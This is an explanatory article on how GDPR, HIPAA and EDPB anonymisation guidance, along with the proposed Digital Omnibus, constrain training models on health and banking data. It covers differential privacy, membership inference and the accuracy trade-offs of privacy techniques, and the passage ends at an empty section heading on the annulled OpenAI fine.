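# Privacy law and model accuracy: how data-protection rules and penalties shape machine learning on health and financial data

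## What the law asks of developers and which techniques they can use

Data-protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, including training machine-learning models on it. This matters most in medicine and finance, where the useful records are also private. For example, a hospital that wants to train a model to detect a disease cannot simply copy its chest scans and patient notes into a training set, even though its doctors read them every day. Patients provided that information for treatment, and developing software is a different purpose. A bank that wants to build a fraud detector from its payment histories has much the same problem.

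In Europe the main rules come from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Deleting patients' names does not by itself exempt a hospital's records. If staff replace the names with codes and someone keeps the key, the records are pseudonymised and still count as personal data. Records fall outside the GDPR only if they are anonymised, meaning that nobody could identify a patient by means they are reasonably likely to use. Regulators apply their own demanding test for anonymisation.

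### The duties that bear on training

The hospital needs a legal basis before it uses patient data. Article 6 lists six, and three matter most for training: the patient's consent, a task in the public interest, and the organisation's "legitimate interests", which count only if the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override them. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their own tasks, so a public hospital will usually rely on the public-interest basis, which must be grounded in EU or national law. A private clinic or a bank can argue legitimate interests.

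Consent is often the most awkward legal basis to rely on, though it looks the simplest. The hospital would have to contact ten years of patients, and any of them could later withdraw consent. Withdrawal does not make the earlier training unlawful, but *Building Legal Datasets* (Soh, 2021) advises developers to remove that person's data from the dataset and regenerate anything already made from it, which for a large model means training it again.

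Health data needs a further justification. Article 9 prohibits the processing of special category data, which includes health, genetic data, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, unless an exemption applies. The hospital might rely on explicit consent, on the exemption for medical diagnosis and care under professional secrecy, or on the one for scientific research, which again depends on EU or national law. Member states may add conditions for health and genetic data, so a project that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another. Financial data is not on the Article 9 list, so a bank faces fewer restrictions than a hospital. However, the GDPR's definition of health data includes information about health care that reveals someone's condition, and a series of payments to a cancer clinic may well meet that definition.

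Purpose limitation is the duty that most obviously affects the use of old records. Under Article 5, an organisation that collected data for one purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one. To judge compatibility, it must consider how closely the purposes relate, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation. The rules are less strict for research. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national privacy regulators that issues common guidance, published a consultation draft, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). Under the draft, a hospital that reuses its records for genuine research does not have to apply the compatibility test, but it must still check that it has a legal basis. The original basis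 is often sufficient. The draft lists six factors for recognising research, and a developer whose project misses some of them must justify calling it research. Privately funded projects can qualify, but a hospital would struggle to justify the label for a tool that speeds up its billing.

The GDPR also demands data minimisation, which means that the hospital may use only the personal data it needs for the purpose. This sounds hostile to machine learning, where developers tend to assume that more data is better. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, turned the duty into an optimisation problem to see how much it would really cost. They treated a training set as a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each feature, and looked for the smallest set of cells that still trains a good model:

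$$\min_B \|B\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\theta_B) - J(\theta) \le \alpha$$

Here $B$ marks the cells to keep and $\|B\|_1$ counts them. $J$ is the average error on the full dataset, $\theta_B$ is the model trained on the kept cells, $\theta$ is the model trained on everything, and $\alpha$ is the loss of quality the developer will accept. In a test on a bank's telemarketing records, from a dataset of 11,162 customers, a simple classifier lost 2% in accuracy with 18.75% of the training data left and 5% with 6.25% left.

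This result supports minimisation, but it has limits. The algorithm needed all of the cells to choose among them, so it helps a bank decide what to keep but is little help in deciding what to collect. The classifier was also a logistic regression on a fairly easy task, and a model that reads chest scans may lose accuracy after much less data is removed. The more worrying finding is that deleting data protected privacy less than legislators seem to have assumed. Because features correlate, a thief with the reduced table can often infer the missing values from the remaining ones.

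Article 25 also requires data protection by design and by default. The hospital must build in safeguards when it decides how to process the data, and it may weigh the state of the art, the cost of implementation and the risk to patients. Pseudonymisation is the only technique the article gives as an example. The GDPR doesn't mention federated learning or differential privacy, so the developer has to choose a technique and defend the choice in the data protection impact assessment. Article 35 requires the hospital to complete this assessment before any large-scale processing of health data. The same duty applies to automated evaluations of people that lead to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, including much credit scoring.

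Article 89 of the GDPR also requires researchers to use data that no longer identify anyone if they can achieve their purpose that way. Under the EDPB draft, they should use anonymised data where they suffice, pseudonymised data where they do not, and directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. This makes model accuracy legally relevant. A hospital has an argument for using pseudonymised scans if it can show that its model fails on anonymised ones, but not if the model works just as well on them. The GDPR does not specify how large a loss of accuracy counts as failure.

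Some of these rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as simplification. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, clarified the legal basis for AI training, and added safeguards under which developers could train on sensitive data. noyb's *AI*, published two days later, argues that companies would enjoy an almost automatic legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. noyb is a privacy campaign group and its tone is polemical, but if its reading is right, banks would have far less to prove under Article 6. Parliament had not settled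 its own position when the governments agreed theirs, and on 17 November Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, still described the amendments as planned, so developers have to work with the existing text for now.

### Fines and orders

Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines, each a fixed sum or a percentage of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower ceiling, €10 million or 2%, applies to failures such as ignoring data protection by design or skipping the impact assessment. The upper ceiling, €20 million or 4%, applies to breaches of the basic principles, including purpose limitation and minimisation, and to processing without a legal basis or an Article 9 exemption.

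For a company with a turnover of €3 billion, the ceilings are €60 million and €120 million. The fixed sums apply to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined up to 40% of it. Regulators must keep each fine proportionate, however, and have to consider the gravity of the breach, whether it was negligent, what type of data it involved, and which technical safeguards the company had in place. A privacy technique that fails can therefore still reduce the fine. Each member state decides whether regulators can fine public bodies, including public hospitals.

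Courts can annul fines, as one did with a fine against OpenAI, and a fine may not be the worst outcome for a developer. Article 58 also lets a regulator issue warnings and reprimands, order a company to change its processing in a specified way by a specified date, suspend transfers of data outside the EU, order the erasure of personal data, and ban processing temporarily or permanently. A ban on processing would stop the hospital from retraining its model, however much money it had. The article does not mention deleting models. Whether an erasure order could cover a model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

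### The American rules

American privacy law varies by sector, and the main statute for health records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. HHS, the federal health department, describes two ways a hospital can de-identify records so that HIPAA's Privacy Rule no longer restricts their use. Under "Safe Harbor", the hospital removes 18 listed identifiers, such as names, account numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under "Expert Determination", a person with suitable statistical expertise finds, and documents, that the risk of identification is "very small". HHS accepts that some risk remains and that both methods lose information. Safe Harbor, for instance, removes the month of admission, which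 a model of seasonal illness would need. Safe Harbor is far easier to apply than the European approach, which requires a hospital to assess what an outsider could plausibly do, but its list stays the same when new outside data make identification easier. For banks and other financial firms, the main federal privacy law is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which requires them to explain how they share customers' information and to protect it.

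### Leaks from the records and leaks from the model

Personal data can leak in two ways. Someone may get hold of the raw records through a hack, a careless transfer or a curious employee. Or someone who never sees the records may learn about a patient by studying the finished model's predictions or internal numbers. Ganesh and colleagues point out that the privacy expectations behind data minimisation mostly concern breaches of the records, while computer scientists who work on private machine learning mostly study leaks from the model. Developers who prevent one kind of leak can easily assume they have prevented both.

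Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It can succeed because models often respond a little differently to examples they trained on, typically with more confidence. If the training data came from an HIV clinic, learning that a neighbour's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Model inversion means using a model's outputs, perhaps along with a few known facts about a person, to estimate a sensitive detail such as a genetic marker. Inversion is harder to interpret as a privacy failure, because a good model captures real patterns. If smoking predicts lung disease, an outsider can estimate the risk for any smoker, including one whose record the hospital never used.

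Anonymisation prevents both leaks, if it works. Before training, the hospital removes or coarsens details until nobody can reasonably link a record to a patient, so the training data contains no recoverable identities for the model to leak. But the details that single people out are often the ones needed to train the model. Soh notes that preventing re-identification may destroy most of a dataset's informative signal.

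Differential privacy protects the finished model. The developer adds a measured amount of random noise to a computation, usually during training with a method called DP-SGD, so that no single record can change the result by much. The developer still holds the raw records in readable form, so anyone who steals them can read them in full.

In federated learning, several hospitals or banks train one model together, but each keeps its raw records on its own machines and sends out only updates to the model. This avoids a central pool of data that someone could steal or misuse. The updates and the final model can still leak information about the records, so developers sometimes add differential privacy.

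Encrypted computation also protects the raw records, in this case from whoever does the computing. With homomorphic encryption, a bank can send encrypted customer data to an outside server, which runs calculations without decrypting the data and returns an encrypted answer that only the bank can read. These calculations are much slower than ordinary ones, and the decrypted answer reveals as much as it would have without the encryption.

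Domain adaptation is mainly a way to recover accuracy. A model trained at one hospital often does worse at another, where the scanners and patients differ, and domain adaptation adjusts it to the new setting. Some versions need only the trained model, so the first hospital doesn't have to share its records. However, sharing the model also shares any information about those records that can be extracted from it.

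Of these techniques, only anonymisation takes a developer outside the GDPR. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients' scans is processing personal data even if the scans never leave the building, so it still needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exemption. The other techniques can help a developer argue that the processing is necessary, proportionate and secure.

### What differential privacy guarantees

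Differential privacy is the only technique here that comes with a number for the strength of its protection against leaks from the result. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that quantifies the risk to people when their information appears in a dataset, and Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, wrote the agency's guidance for judging claims about it. The formal definition concerns a randomised procedure $M$, which in machine learning is the whole training run. Take any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible outcomes. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

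$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

Including or leaving out one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the privacy budget. When $\varepsilon$ is 0, no person's record has any influence, so the model can learn nothing from the data. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, the factor is at most about 2.7, and when it is 10, at most about 22,000.

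An observer who starts out 50% sure that a patient was in the training data can become at most 73% sure by studying a model trained with an epsilon of 1. With an epsilon of 10, the limit is 99.995%, so the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing. Real attacks may fall far short of that limit, and researchers often test models with epsilon values of this size to see what leaks in practice. The evidence of protection then depends on which attacks they tried rather than on the proof.

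Several details affect what a stated epsilon means. Epsilons add up across analyses of the same records, so two analyses with an epsilon of 1 each have a combined guarantee of 2. If a hospital applies the guarantee to each scan rather than each patient, the epsilon for a patient with five scans can be up to five times the stated one. Most work on deep learning also uses a looser definition, which adds a small term $\delta$ to the right-hand side. This term is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails, and developers should set it far below one divided by the number of records. Differential privacy does not hide general patterns, so the outsider can still guess that a smoker has lung disease.

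### Measuring what a model loses

Assessing how much these requirements and techniques reduce a model's performance requires a way to measure that performance. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when the thing to detect is rare. If 100 of 10,000 card payments are fraudulent and a model flags 150 payments, 75 of them correctly, it makes 100 mistakes (75 false alarms and 25 missed frauds). Its accuracy is therefore 99%, the same as that of a model that never flags a payment.

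The F1 score separates the two. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the model catches, by taking their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The first model has a precision of 50% and a recall of 75%, which gives an F1 of 60%. The model that never raises an alarm catches no cases, so its F1 is 0. Medical researchers more often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. Unlike F1, the AUROC does not depend on the hospital's alarm threshold. A privacy technique can therefore leave a model's AUROC almost unchanged and still make the model worse at the threshold doctors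 use.

With any of these techniques, stronger protection means lower accuracy, and how much lower depends on the amount of data, the task and the method. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of patients with some diagnosis and adds noise for differential privacy. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so the noise can be the same size however many patients there are. With the standard method, its typical size is about 1.4 at an epsilon of 1 and about 14 at an epsilon of 0.1, which gives stronger protection. Either amount is negligible in a count of 10,000, but the larger one makes a count of 20 patients with a rare disease nearly useless. Training a model is far more complicated than counting, but there too noise usually does less damage with large datasets than small ones, and with common conditions than rare ones.

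The accuracy lost by deleting data can depend on the method. In the bank data of Ganesh and colleagues, algorithms that chose which cells to delete could remove more data than random deletion or ordinary feature selection for the same loss of accuracy. A poor result with one method is therefore weak evidence about the technique in general.

Soh argues that restricting developers to lawful data and features does not always reduce the performance of the best model they can build. Performance need not fall if the law leaves all the relevant data available, or if the best possible dataset is lawful anyway. Soh also suggests that a legal limit could improve a model by forcing the developer to leave out noisy data. Although a constraint can never raise the maximum in a strict optimisation, this can happen in machine learning because developers fit a model to one set of records and judge it on another,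 and a model with less noise to fit may do better on new patients. Soh reports no experiment to test this.

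## When European regulators treat data and models as anonymous

Developers want to anonymise data because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. A company that receives truly anonymous loan histories can train on them for any purpose, keep them indefinitely and sell the resulting model. It needs no legal basis or impact assessment, and customers have no right to have the data erased. A model can also be anonymous, in which case the bank that trained it can share it without checking whether each recipient may lawfully hold its customers' data.

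The GDPR applies to the process of anonymising records because that process is itself a use of personal data. A hospital therefore needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exemption to anonymise its records. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) is a consultation draft that the board adopted on 7 July. Under the draft, the hospital can presume that its original basis and exemption cover anonymisation if this step is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. The GDPR continues to apply to any original records the hospital keeps. It also applies whenever someone runs an anonymous model on a real patient or loan applicant.

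### From tables to trained models

In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, published Opinion 05/2014 on anonymisation techniques. The working party told companies to check whether anyone could still single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer information about them. If a company kept its original customer-level records, a copy with identifiers removed generally remained personal data, even when someone else held it. But the working party mostly considered tables, and it did not settle whether the numbers that make up a trained model could contain personal data.

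The EDPB addressed that question in December 2024, at the request of Ireland's data-protection authority. In Opinion 28/2024 it concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, even though it stores numbers instead of records. The model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting any person's training data from the model itself is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

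The developer has to provide evidence that the model is anonymous. This can cover how it chose and cleaned the training data, whether it used a technique such as differential privacy, whether filters limit the model's outputs, and how well the model resisted membership inference, model inversion and similar attacks. A regulator may reject the claim of anonymity solely because documentation is missing, since the GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply. A chest-scan classifier that returns only a probability for each disease probably reveals less personal data than a chatbot trained on patient notes, but the hospital would still have to test it.

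In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another difficulty in *EDPS v SRB*. One organisation may be able to identify people in a file when another cannot. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

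The court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the commenters, the comments could be anonymous for Deloitte and personal for the SRB. The SRB still had to tell the commenters about Deloitte. As the EDPB explains the ruling, the duty to inform arises when an organisation collects the data, and at that time the SRB knew who the commenters were. Likewise, a bank that sends coded loan records to a research firm has to tell its customers about the firm, even if the firm can't identify them.

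### Whose ability to identify people counts

The 2026 draft updates the 2014 criteria and incorporates the court's approach. For the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without learning their name. For example, an advertising company identifies a user when it recognises their browser on several websites and picks adverts for them. For anonymity, the likelihood of identification can be above zero but must be insignificant in practice, because identification is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would require something the law effectively prevents.

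The developer must then work out whose ability to identify people matters. If a hospital sends coded excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute, and the institute decides for itself what to do with them, the test is whether the institute can identify the patients. If a contractor analyses records on a retailer's instructions, the test is whether the retailer can identify the people in them, and if it can, the records are personal data for both. A cloud company that trains a model on a bank's behalf is therefore handling personal data even if it cannot recognise the bank's customers itself. The research institute can also lose its exemption if it is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who might identify the patients.

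The EDPB offers two ways to assess whether data are anonymous. Under the contextual approach, the developer examines each likely holder of the data separately, considering that holder's access, resources and outside information. Under the simplified approach, the developer ignores these differences and asks whether anyone could identify a person. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes the simplified approach as more conservative but easier to apply. The main risk of the simplified approach is that a developer will treat anonymous data as personal. With the contextual approach, a developer may overlook a dataset that some recipient holds and wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and switching to the contextual one if a possible attack is found. A complainant cannot use a failure under the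 simplified approach as proof that the data are personal.

One of the EDPB's examples shows that whether data is anonymous can depend heavily on context. A research institute holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. A neighbour who knew those details and knew that the patient was in the table could look up the diagnosis. The institute has strong security and no record of which patients it included. It accepts that hackers might steal the table but considers it extremely unlikely that people who know the patients would then receive it. On that assumption, no likely holder knows who is in the table, so none can link a diagnosis to a patient. The assumption is rather optimistic, because thieves sometimes publish stolen medical records, and anyone, including neighbours, can then search them.

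### The three criteria

Whichever approach the developer chooses, the data must meet three criteria. One of them, No Record Isolation, requires that the data contain no combination of values unique to one person. A record here means everything in the dataset that the holder knows is about the same person, even if it fills several rows. Ten hospital visits by one patient therefore form one record, which is much more likely to be unique than any single visit.

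No Linkage depends on whether someone can link a record to another record about the same individual in another dataset, according to *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft. Adding noise to the values is an unreliable defence because some linkage attacks work despite errors, and the EDPB warns that it is hard to tell how much inaccuracy would be enough. Data are more likely to pass if nobody has recorded them, or anything correlated with them, elsewhere. For example, opinion poll answers without demographic details may pass.

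The No Inference criterion requires that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, rely on the data being tested, and go beyond what general knowledge or data about the wider population could have supplied.

Data that meet all three criteria count as anonymous. If they fail one, the developer must investigate further. If a record is unique, the developer checks whether a holder could use it, perhaps with linked data, to single the person out. For example, a patient's blood reading may be unique, but it may be useless for finding the patient if nobody else recorded it. If a record links to another dataset, the developer tests the combined information against the criteria again. If the combination reveals who the person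 is, the data are personal. A developer who found the problem under the simplified approach can still check whether any actual holder could exploit it.

Anonymisation has to protect everyone in the dataset. If one customer in 100,000 can be identified, the bank must treat the whole table as containing personal data unless it handles that customer's record separately. This complicates machine learning because unusual people are the easiest to identify, and a model often needs unusual cases to learn about rare diseases or fraud.

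### Comparing results with and without one person

No Inference is the most important criterion for trained models, which usually contain no rows to isolate or link. It is also the hardest to apply, because the developer has to distinguish predictions based on general patterns from those that leak someone's record.

Ideally, the developer traces how someone reached the inference. That is rarely possible with a neural network, so the EDPB offers a comparison instead. The developer applies the anonymisation process $A$ to the original dataset $D$ to produce $A(D)$, which could be a table, a set of statistics or a model. The developer then removes everything about one person, whom the EDPB calls John Smith, from $D$ to get $D'$, and runs the same process to produce $A(D')$. If a prediction about Smith works equally well from $A(D)$ and $A(D')$, it cannot depend on his record, because $D'$ does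 not contain it, and must come from data about other people who resemble him. If the prediction works only from $A(D)$, it relies on Smith's data. A developer who has deleted the original dataset can instead try to show that general knowledge or population data would have supported the same inference.

This is very close to differential privacy, which uses epsilon to limit the same difference. The EDPB's comparison removes all of Smith's data, so the matching differential privacy guarantee covers a whole person rather than a single scan or payment.

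Differential privacy also avoids the retraining needed to compare models with and without Smith's data. Training usually involves chance, so two models can differ even when they learn from identical data. To see Smith's effect, a developer would have to train many models with Smith's data and many without it, and repeating that for 100,000 customers is impractical. A differentially private training method limits every customer's effect on the model in a single training run.

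Suppose training without Smith's record would produce a model that labels Smith a likely defaulter in 10% of runs. With an epsilon of 0.1, including the record can raise that figure to at most about 11%. The limit rises to about 27% with an epsilon of 1 and to above 99.99% with an epsilon of 10.

The EDPB does not say which of these would be acceptable, and its No Inference test sets no epsilon or maximum success rate for an attack. The closest it comes to a threshold is in a footnote, where an inference counts if it produces a "significantly different" belief about the person, one "on which an action could turn". Elsewhere the EDPB asks whether an attack is precise and reliable enough to let someone treat a person differently. Read literally, a requirement that predictions work the same way with and without Smith would allow only an epsilon of zero, and a model trained that way learns nothing.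 Some difference must therefore be acceptable, and the developer has to argue how much.

The two tests can also give different results. Differential privacy holds against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset, while the EDPB considers only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A model with no formal guarantee might therefore pass the legal test if realistic attacks fail, and one with a formal guarantee might not pass if epsilon is large and an attack works.

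### A bank's loan table and its model

Suppose a bank has 100,000 loan records and wants to share them with an independent firm that studies credit risk. The bank deletes the names and account numbers, but each record still contains a date of birth, a postcode, an income, the date and size of the loan, and two years of monthly repayments.

This table fails No Record Isolation, since hardly any two customers borrowed the same amount on the same day. The bank can replace exact values with ranges, but the repayment histories could still single customers out. Even if the bank marks each month only as "on time" or "late", 24 months allow almost 16.8 million patterns. Thousands of reliable customers will share the pattern with no late payments, but customers who missed payments irregularly may each have a unique one. Their records are also the most useful for training a model to predict default.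 If the bank merges or removes them, it loses some of the information that made the table worth sharing.

To assess No Linkage, the bank has to consider what other data the firm could obtain. A property register might show when someone took out a mortgage on a particular house, and the firm may already hold credit files on the same people. A unique record that matches one of those files would identify the customer. The bank could match the table against its original records, so the table would normally remain personal data for the bank even if the firm could not identify anyone.

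The EDPB illustrates No Inference with a bank's loan data. An anonymised dataset shows that people with a certain combination of attributes tend not to repay. The bank applies this pattern to a new applicant and concludes that the applicant is a high risk. This conclusion is personal data and may lead the bank to refuse the loan, but it does not make the dataset personal, because the dataset never included the applicant's record.

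Now suppose the bank trains a default model on the table and gives the firm only the model. Anna, an existing customer, once defaulted even though people with her income and job nearly always repay. Her predicted risk is about 5% in models trained without her record and about 70% in models trained with it. A firm that knows Anna's income and job can query the model and learn something about her that it couldn't have learned from customers like her. This inference is specific and meaningful, so the model fails the test for anonymity. If the two figures were 5% and 6%, the bank could argue that the model had learned a general pattern. The guidelines don't specify whether 5% and 15% would be close enough.

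Anna's case also shows that average results are not enough. An attack on the bank's model might do little better than guessing across all customers but still succeed against a few unusual ones. The EDPB would count that as a successful attack if the attacker could tell, with enough confidence, which guesses were right. In one of its examples, someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees and gets only one right, but the attack does not violate the criterion because the attacker has no way to know whose salary it is.

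Training with differential privacy would limit Anna's influence on the model and probably make it somewhat less accurate for customers like her, but it would not anonymise the table.

### Synthetic data, encryption and contracts

Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates to imitate real ones. They are not automatically anonymous, even though no row is meant to describe a real customer. The EDPB groups them with AI models as data that represent correlations in the original information. Someone may be able to query either one with facts about a person and obtain new facts about them. If the result is specific and meaningful, the data fail No Inference. A generator that has memorised Anna's record could also reproduce it, or a close copy, in the synthetic table.

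The EDPB also lists membership inference, which means working out whether a person's data was used to train a model, as one way to draw a relevant inference. For a bank, this matters far more with a dataset of defaulters than with one of ordinary borrowers, because being in the dataset reveals that the person defaulted.

Encryption can support anonymisation by keeping outsiders from reading the data, but it does not anonymise the data itself, because it is designed to be reversible. The developer has to consider who holds the key and whether anyone could realistically break the encryption without it. A firm's contractual promise not to identify anyone is weaker still. The EDPB says developers should not treat such a promise as equivalent to a legal ban and should use it only alongside technical measures. Even with a legal ban, developers cannot assume compliance if there is concrete evidence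 that the people concerned don't obey the law. The board also warns developers against arguing that nobody would want to identify the people in the data, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.

The effort needed to identify people is falling. According to the EDPB, most documented techniques already run on ordinary computers within a reasonable time, and the harder part is often finding the additional information. It expects AI, especially agents that carry out tasks on their own, to make both easier. A bank that relies on "disproportionate effort" today may therefore lose that argument later, and data that were anonymous would become personal again. The EDPB recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment, which work reasonably well for a table on the bank's own server but help much less with a model the bank has already published, because it cannot retrieve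 the copies.

### The argument that models are personal data

The legal case for treating some models as personal data predates all of this guidance. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, compared a model to a pseudonymised dataset, in which records are coded and a separate key links them to people. Such a dataset remains personal data under the GDPR. Suppose a company has a model and a list of facts about some of the people in its training data. If the company can combine the two to recover further details from the training records, the model corresponds to the coded records and the list to the key.

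They argued that this holds most clearly when one company has both the model and the list, but saw legal precedent for applying it when different companies have them. Their evidence included an attack on facial-recognition systems in which researchers reconstructed faces well enough for skilled crowdworkers to pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. Some models reveal training data without an attack. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, needs some of its training examples to make predictions, so anyone who receives the model also receives those examples.

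If such a model is personal data, people in the training set gain rights over the model, including rights to information, erasure and objection, and whoever holds the model has to secure it and limit how long they keep it. Veale and colleagues knew of no documented attack outside research and said it was unclear how well the attacks would work in practice.

Opinion 28/2024 largely adopts their position, since it makes anonymity depend on what people can extract from a model. A model trained on personal data can therefore be anonymous, but it can lose that status if someone invents a better attack. The SRB ruling complicates their argument about separate companies, because a recipient who has no list of facts, and no realistic way to get one, may hold an anonymous model even though the same model is personal data for the bank that trained it.

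### The dispute over a standard that depends on the holder

Businesses that favour the court's approach have a reasonable point about incentives. If coded data were personal for everyone as long as somebody had the key, a research firm would gain little legal advantage from receiving coded records instead of named ones. It would also owe duties to people it could not identify. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, a commentary that is scathing about civil-society critics of the ruling, makes the related argument that if lawful anonymisation becomes too unattractive, companies will keep processing personal data under messier and more opaque arrangements, which would not help the people concerned.

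Privacy advocates worry most about companies that can act on people without knowing their names. At a stakeholder event summarised by the EDPB (2026), some participants asked the board to reconsider the singling-out criterion. Others argued that online identifiers are personal data because companies use them to target individuals. The July draft adopts the second group's view, as its example of the advertising company shows.

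The draft also closes some of the more obvious loopholes, since a company cannot escape data-protection law by outsourcing the work or by passing the data to someone who can identify people. Enforcement is harder because each holder judges for itself whether its data are anonymous. A holder that decides they are will not tell the people concerned that it has their data, so those people are unlikely to complain, and a regulator may never see the assessment.

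### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wanted to settle the matter by changing the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, information would not have been personal for an organisation with no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another organisation had such means. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the Commission presented this as taking account of the Court of Justice's case law. But the proposal would also have let an organisation ignore whether a later recipient could identify people. That conflicts with the EDPB's reading of the case law, under which data is personal for the sender too if it is likely to be transferred to someone who can identify people.

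The EDPB and the EDPS jointly objected to the change. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the supervisor, said in remarks quoted by White that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". A draft circulated among governments in February 2026 dropped the change, which the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In August, Germany and Sweden still wanted to exclude information from the rules when an organisation could not identify the person, while Portugal wanted no change, according to Tar's *Trio of EU countries differ over personal data definition in Digital Omnibus* (2026).

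The compromise keeps the existing definition of personal data and deals with the issue through pseudonymisation. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes a text of 3 September under which pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes the position that governments agreed on 21 October as a relative definition of personal data, backed by a new article on pseudonymisation. This is consistent with keeping the old definition because the court already reads its wording as relative.

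A Council of the EU working paper explains an earlier version of that article. That version would move language about identifiability from the GDPR's introductory recitals into its binding text and instruct the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people. Regulators would then decide much of what the politicians left open. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the Council for this in June, arguing that much of the promised reform had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, also complained of a step in entirely the wrong direction.

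The Commission proposed an article on AI training that would expressly allow companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Governments opposed it in April, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that it had been dropped. The September compromise restored it, and the October position includes it as Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that AI providers often rely on legitimate interests already, and that the article would give this disputed practice a firm legal basis.

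noyb's objection is that the article contains no real safeguards. It refers to people's right to object and to companies' duty to take protective measures, but both would apply anyway. noyb expects companies to use data that people entered decades ago, including data about people who were never their customers. It may be overstating how automatic the permission would be. The article refers to the existing legitimate-interest provision, which requires a company to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, and a court could hold that this balancing survives. EDRi makes the more cautious criticism in EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* that the rule risks creating a presumption in favour of large-scale reuse.

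An easier legal basis would make anonymisation less valuable to a bank, because the bank could more readily train on identifiable records. A hospital would still need an Article 9 exemption. The proposed exemption for sensitive data would cover both developing and operating AI systems, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

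None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that Germany wanted an impact assessment first. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, and it cannot begin negotiating a final text with the governments until then.

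The anonymisation guidelines are also provisional. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the public consultation ends on 30 October 2026. The EDPB usually takes months to turn comments into a final version, so a bank testing its loan model now has to work from the July draft. The EDPB does not expect organisations to reassess datasets they already found anonymous under the 2014 opinion, though it recommends checking them from time to time.

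## The annulled OpenAI fine and orders to delete models

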